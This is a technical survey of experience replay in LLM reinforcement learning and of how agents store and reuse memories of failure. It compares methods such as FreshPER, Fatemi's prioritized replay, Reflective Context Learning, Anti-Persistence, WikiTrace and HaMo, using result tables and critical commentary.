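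The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models use each attempt for one update and then discard it. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the attempts and replayed those with the largest rewards or penalties. This did worse than no replay on all seven of their main tasks, which they attribute to how quickly a large model changes. If D measures how far the current model has moved from the one that made the attempts (the KL divergence), n old attempts are worth at most n · e^(−D) new ones. At D = 2, that is 14% of n.

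Their method, FreshPER, therefore lets each priority decay with age:

priority = (|reward| + ε) · e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the number of training steps since the attempt. With the usual τ of 500, a priority halves about every 350 steps. The table shows the best score that each method reached during training:

| Task | No replay | Priority only | Priority with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
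| Competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, easier version | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Frozen lake, from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

On the box-pushing puzzle, a τ of 1,500 was as bad as no decay. The results are good evidence that replaying old attempts does harm, but weaker evidence for using reward to choose which attempts to replay. This is because the experiments don't test uniform replay with the same decay, and the models that use replay also get two extra updates for each batch of new attempts. Where failed attempts earn zero reward, their priority is also close to zero, so the model mostly replays its successes rather than its failures.

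A failed attempt can still contain good steps, so *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) prioritises individual steps for replay. To find likely mistakes, it favours steps where a second model that judges them has a higher loss. With the priority exponent α set to 0.1, a step with ten times the loss is replayed only about 1.3 times as often.

Another way to avoid training on outdated attempts is to store the problem and have the current model try it again. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) does this with GRPO, an algorithm in which the model answers a problem several times and each answer is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Each problem's priority is the average squared difference from that average, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. With eight answers, a problem with four correct has a priority of 0.25, one with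 a single correct answer has 0.11, and one with none has zero. A problem that the model always fails gives GRPO no signal, because no answer is better than the others.

Fatemi therefore moves very hard problems from the main queue into a separate pool. The program retests three of them every ten steps, and any problem that the model sometimes solves returns to the queue. Retesting is useful because the model improves, and because eight failures are weak evidence that it can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Problems that the model always solves go into a similar pool, and the program retests one every ten steps in case the model has forgotten how to solve it.

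Fatemi first removed about 12% of the problems, keeping only those that a stronger model solved more than half the time, so that the rest would be learnable in a short run. More than 60% of the remaining problems were still impossible or nearly impossible for Qwen2.5 7B, the model in training. Over 250 steps on a sample of 1,000 problems, prioritising almost always scored higher than uniform sampling on two mathematics tests. Fatemi calls this a proof of concept, and one of the tests has only 30 problems. The run retested unsolved problems only about 75 times, too few to show whether returning to them helps.

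## Written memories of failure in language-model agents

Fatemi's method keeps hard problems so that the model can train on them again. An agent built on a language model can also use its failures without changing the model's weights. It writes notes about past attempts, and a program puts the relevant notes into the prompt for the next task. In Reflexion, an early method from 2023, the model writes a critique of its failed attempt and gets that critique as input when it tries again.

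Systems that keep notes across many tasks mostly work like this:

1. The agent receives a task, such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf in a simulated house.
2. A program searches the store for entries from similar tasks and copies them into the prompt.
3. The agent acts step by step and either succeeds or fails.
4. The program stores the whole attempt, called a trajectory, or a language model condenses it into a short rule and the program stores that.

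### What carries over from replay

New data cannot cause interference when the agent's weights are fixed. A bad note is also easier to undo than a bad gradient step, because deleting the note stops the agent from reading it.

As in replay, the program has to choose what to store and retrieve, because a prompt holds only so much text. Condensing a long attempt into one rule saves space, as JPEG compression does for images, but it may drop the conditions under which the rule held. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which shortening an agent's running context lost 60% of the facts in it. A wrong rule can mislead an agent much as a wrong label misleads a classifier, and it takes effect the first time the agent reads it.

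*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that such an agent never gets better at anything, because after a thousand sessions its notes have grown but its weights are the same. Notes can still beat training in practice. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a pre-registered study of an agent that acts in an environment, found in an exploratory comparison that adding retrieved experience to a model raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. In the pre-registered comparison, retrieval beat training the experience into the weights by 23 points.

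An agent can repeat a mistake even after writing a lesson about it. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent attempted 500 tasks in sequence, adapting as it went, and failed 142 of them. For 115 of these failures (81%), at least one similar failure came later. The count leaves out similar tasks that the agent solved, so the lessons may still have prevented some repeats.

### A failure buffer for a playbook

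Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, apply the tools of ordinary training to written notes. The agent's notes form a playbook, a list of separate entries that goes into every prompt. One of the tools is a failure buffer, which holds tasks instead of lessons or old attempts:

1. Draw a batch of B tasks. A share ρ of them comes from the failure buffer and the rest from the full training set, both at random:

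   x_1, …, x_B ~ (1 − ρ) · Uniform(all tasks) + ρ · Uniform(failure buffer)

2. The agent attempts the tasks with the current playbook. Any task it fails enters the buffer.
3. A second model reads each failed attempt and writes a diagnosis. A further model call turns the diagnoses into edits that add, change or delete single entries.
4. A buffered task "graduates", meaning that it leaves the buffer, after the agent passes it n_grad times in a row.
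5. A buffered task also leaves after n_evict failures in a row, because the playbook may be unable to help with it.

The number of replayed tasks is ρB rounded down, so the experiments' settings of ρ = 0.5 and B = 3 give one replayed task and two fresh ones. Vassilyev and colleagues give no values for the two thresholds, though these matter. If two passes were enough to graduate, a task that the agent solves half the time by luck would have a 25% chance of graduating after its first two replays, even if the playbook had not improved.

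The agent attempts each replayed task afresh, so the buffer can't hold outdated attempts. Eviction keeps hopeless tasks from dominating the buffer, much as Goldilocks leaves out the slowest-learned images. However, the full training set stays available throughout, so this setting is easier than continual learning with limited access to old data.

The experiments used two small agent models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the diagnoses and edits. AppWorld tests agents on everyday tasks they do by writing code, BrowseComp+ on web research, and RewardBench2 on judging answers. The table shows scores on new tasks after 30 rounds. The baseline is ACE, an existing playbook method, and the full system adds the failure buffer and five other components.

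| Test and agent | Baseline | Baseline with failure buffer | Full system | Full system without failure buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, Gemini | 83.3 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| AppWorld normal, GPT | 86.9 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| AppWorld challenge, Gemini | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| AppWorld challenge, GPT | 80.7 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 74.9 |
| BrowseComp+, Gemini | 37.3 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
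| BrowseComp+, GPT | 50.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| RewardBench2, Gemini | 79.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| RewardBench2, GPT | 62.7 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 59.4 |

Adding the buffer to the baseline raised scores in six of the eight settings, but the average gain was under one point. Removing it from the full system lowered scores in six of the eight, by five points on average and 18 in the worst case. Vassilyev and colleagues take this as a sign that the components depend on each other. Chance probably contributes too. Without the buffer, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 33.3 on BrowseComp+, below the 40.7 it reached with its empty starting playbook, even though five other components were still in use. The test has 150 questions, so a 2.7-point difference is four questions.

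Updating the playbook can also make the agent fail tasks it used to solve, because an edit made for a new failure can spoil an entry that earlier tasks relied on. Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 AppWorld tasks during training. Every version of the method solved each task at least once, but none solved more than 93% of them at the same time. With the failure buffer, the agent began failing recently solved tasks more often than with any other component, though it usually solved them again after the buffer replayed them.

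### Agents imitate what they retrieve

Other systems show the agent its old attempts as examples instead of lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three of these, one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks in network traffic. In all three, the more closely a new task resembles the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the old output, whether or not the old output was right. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

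The agents started with the same 100 to 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. What they stored along the way made a large difference to their success rates:

| Attempts added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

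Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new because the agent copied its errors, stored the copies and later copied those. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time after reading a correct record and 10% of the time after reading a wrong one. Its accuracy stays at 90% if it stores only correct answers, but drifts down to 50% if it stores everything, and settles there because new records are then right as often as old ones. To check that copied errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent improved immediately, and when it stored everything, its lead over the uncorrected agent kept growing as it worked through more tasks.

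Some correct records are also poor examples, because their tasks resemble the new one but need different answers. Xiong and colleagues therefore deleted records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised success to 42.7% on health records, 51.8% on driving and 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered success to 34.0% on driving and 53.1% on network attacks. Deletion therefore depends on judging results accurately, which is difficult for an agent at work because it seldom has the correct answers.

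The best storage rule in these tests keeps no failures. An agent that imitates its examples will imitate a failed one, so a failure is more useful as a warning than as an example. A failed attempt can still contain good steps, as *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out, and a successful one can contain local mistakes. A language model usually has to judge which steps mattered, and it can be wrong.

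### Rules that regenerate their own errors

Suppose an agent fails to buy a product after filtering the search by price, and the model concludes that it should never use the price filter. Later attempts avoid the filter, so when the model next reviews the stored attempts, none of the successful ones used it. The model may then infer the same rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

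Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but never the rules inferred from them. For each task, it does the following:

1. Look up how up to ten similar past tasks went, and which of four modes each one used. The modes are reading past attempts directly, extracting action patterns from successes, extracting a plan from successes, and extracting warnings from failures.
2. Give each mode a score, its average past reward plus a bonus that is larger for modes with few trials. The average gives more weight to recent and similar tasks. The reward is the outcome minus 0.05 for each extra model call.
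3. Retrieve about five past attempts that suit the best mode, and have the model write guidance from them if the mode requires it.
4. Attempt the task, store the new trajectory and its outcome, and discard the guidance.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested this with three language models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, the average success rate on new tasks was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored trajectories of past attempts, 49.0% with stored rules drawn from those attempts, and 49.3% with both. An agent without memory reached about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average.

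The most direct test changed only whether the method stored the guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings, by 28 and 12 points with Llama 4 Scout and by 3 and 7 with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model. The warnings from failures were also useful enough that the method kept choosing them, on 14% to 29% of tasks depending on the setting.

The evidence that errors lead to new harmful rules is weaker. In most of the six settings, rules inferred from attempts made under a harmful rule were more often harmful themselves. But "harmful" meant only that attempts using the rule succeeded less often, so a rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks would be labeled harmful even if it caused none of the failures. In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% (about seven tasks) without rules, 40% (about twelve) with correct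 rules and 20% (about six) with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong rules therefore led to about one fewer success than no rules.

### Linking each lesson to its evidence

If rules cause failures because the agent cannot check them, another remedy is to keep the rules and attach the evidence for them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which agents with memory failed tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model compared the runs and attributed 184 of the failures (52%) to following something in memory. In 70 of these the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task.

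Average scores hide such failures, so Lee and colleagues measure two rates. Gain is the success rate with memory on tasks that the agent usually fails without it. Regression is the failure rate with memory on tasks that it usually solves. If p is the share of tasks it usually solves,

success rate with memory = p · (1 − Regression) + (1 − p) · Gain

When an agent already succeeds on 80% of tasks (p = 0.8), one point of Regression cancels four points of Gain, so bad lessons matter most when the agent is already competent.

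WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average score over eight test sets was 79.5 without memory, between 80.3 and 81.7 with three existing memory methods, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked lessons. Regression fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with the links. Running the agent again without memory gave 9.7%, because an agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time.

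Checking evidence probably explains only part of the improvement. In the three simulated text worlds, the agent did better than with the lessons alone even when it opened no source, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The instruction to doubt lessons may have been enough to make it more selective. The advantage was larger when the agent did open a source, especially after something had gone wrong, although the agent chose when to look.

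Lee and colleagues also give the clearest comparison of failures with successes. On Minecraft crafting problems and science experiments, lessons from failed attempts alone gave higher scores than lessons from successful attempts alone, and using both was best. But lessons from failures also produced the highest Regression, 9.3% on crafting and 9.4% on science experiments when the agent could not see the attempts behind them. When the lessons linked to those attempts, the rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that worked. The agent without links followed the lesson and failed. The agent with links found a successful attempt that used the procedure and completed the task.

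### Harm from failure text in the prompt

A correct warning can also do harm if it is in the prompt at the wrong time. Advice to broaden a search after several empty results is useful only once those results occur, which no program can foresee when it selects notes at the start of a task. *Sentry* (2026) removed the lessons about failures from an ACE playbook and found that, on average, they had done more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. Showing the lessons only when the matching failure happened worked better than showing them all the time.

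Retrieved memories can be especially harmful when similar-looking tasks have opposite goals. In *STRATA* (2026), a memory system called Hermes retrieved a step-by-step procedure for the wrong goal, and the agent followed it exactly, scoring −100 on tasks that an agent without memory solved. Abstract advice was safer but helped less. Linking entries with opposite goals, so that a warning appears with the procedure, raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

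An agent also accumulates failure text within a single attempt, because its prompt includes every action so far and every error message. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of this history consists of failed actions and their error messages. Qwen3-8B succeeded at ALFWorld tasks 40.1% of the time with no failure text in the history and 6.7% of the time when failure text filled 40% or more of it.

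Factors other than the text could explain most of that 33-point gap. Hard tasks cause more errors and also end in failure more often. An attempt that is going badly also runs to the 20-turn limit, which leaves more time for errors, while a successful attempt ends as soon as it succeeds.

To isolate the effect of the text, Wang, An and colleagues paused attempts a quarter or half of the way through and inserted extra turns into the history. The state of the simulated house and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. Some attempts got invalid actions with error messages, and others got neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in points:

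| Inserted turns | Point in the attempt | Failure text | Neutral text | Extra effect of failure text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | A quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | A quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

With three inserted turns, most of the loss came from the extra length alone. The content of the failures accounted for a further 1.9 to 3.8 points, and three repeats of the quarter-way test gave almost the same numbers. This effect is real but far smaller than the gap in the raw data. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one to three inserted turns may fill much less than 40% of the history.

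Real failures may reduce success more than inserted ones do. Deleting the last failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain comes only from attempts with at least two failures, and some of those attempts may have been stuck repeating an invalid action. The deletions also had no neutral control. The experiments covered only the history of the current attempt, in one small model and one simulated environment, so they provide little evidence about lessons stored from earlier tasks.

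### Joining written notes to replay in the weights

Notes and training can also work together. Bi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*, combine them in a method called HaMo, which trains a model on one environment after another:

1. A language model condenses each new trajectory into an "experience card" with the task, the starting conditions and an outline of the solution. Every card stays in the store.
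2. The program selects a few trajectories for training. It finds the three cards most similar to each card, then repeatedly picks the card that appears in the most of these lists not yet covered.
3. A LoRA adapter trains on the selected trajectories and on replayed ones from earlier environments, with relevant cards in the prompt.
4. On a new task, the model again receives the most relevant cards.

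Suppose card A is among the closest matches for tasks 1 to 4, card B for tasks 1 to 3, and card C only for task 5. The program picks A and then C, because A already covers all of B's tasks. This rule selects widely useful experience over hard examples, and the trajectories are expert demonstrations, not the agent's own failures.

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, then ALFWorld, then WebShop. The final scores, out of 100, were:

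| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Cards only, weights fixed | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Training only, no cards or replay | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

Using cards alone barely changed the scores but caused no forgetting. Training alone initially brought the ScienceWorld score to 54.0, but it fell by more than half in later stages. HaMo kept its ScienceWorld score at 52.4 from the first stage to the last, but when the environments came in a different order, the score dropped from 55.2 to 47.4.

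Cards alone gave a weak result, whereas retrieval had a 23-point lead in *Externalise the Memory*, where the model reading the notes already had a trained adapter. Notes may only help a model that can use them, and HaMo aims to produce such a model by training with cards in the prompt. But the training-only version in the table lacks both the cards and the replay, and replay alone prevents a good deal of forgetting in other settings. A version with replay but no cards would separate their effects, and Bi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.
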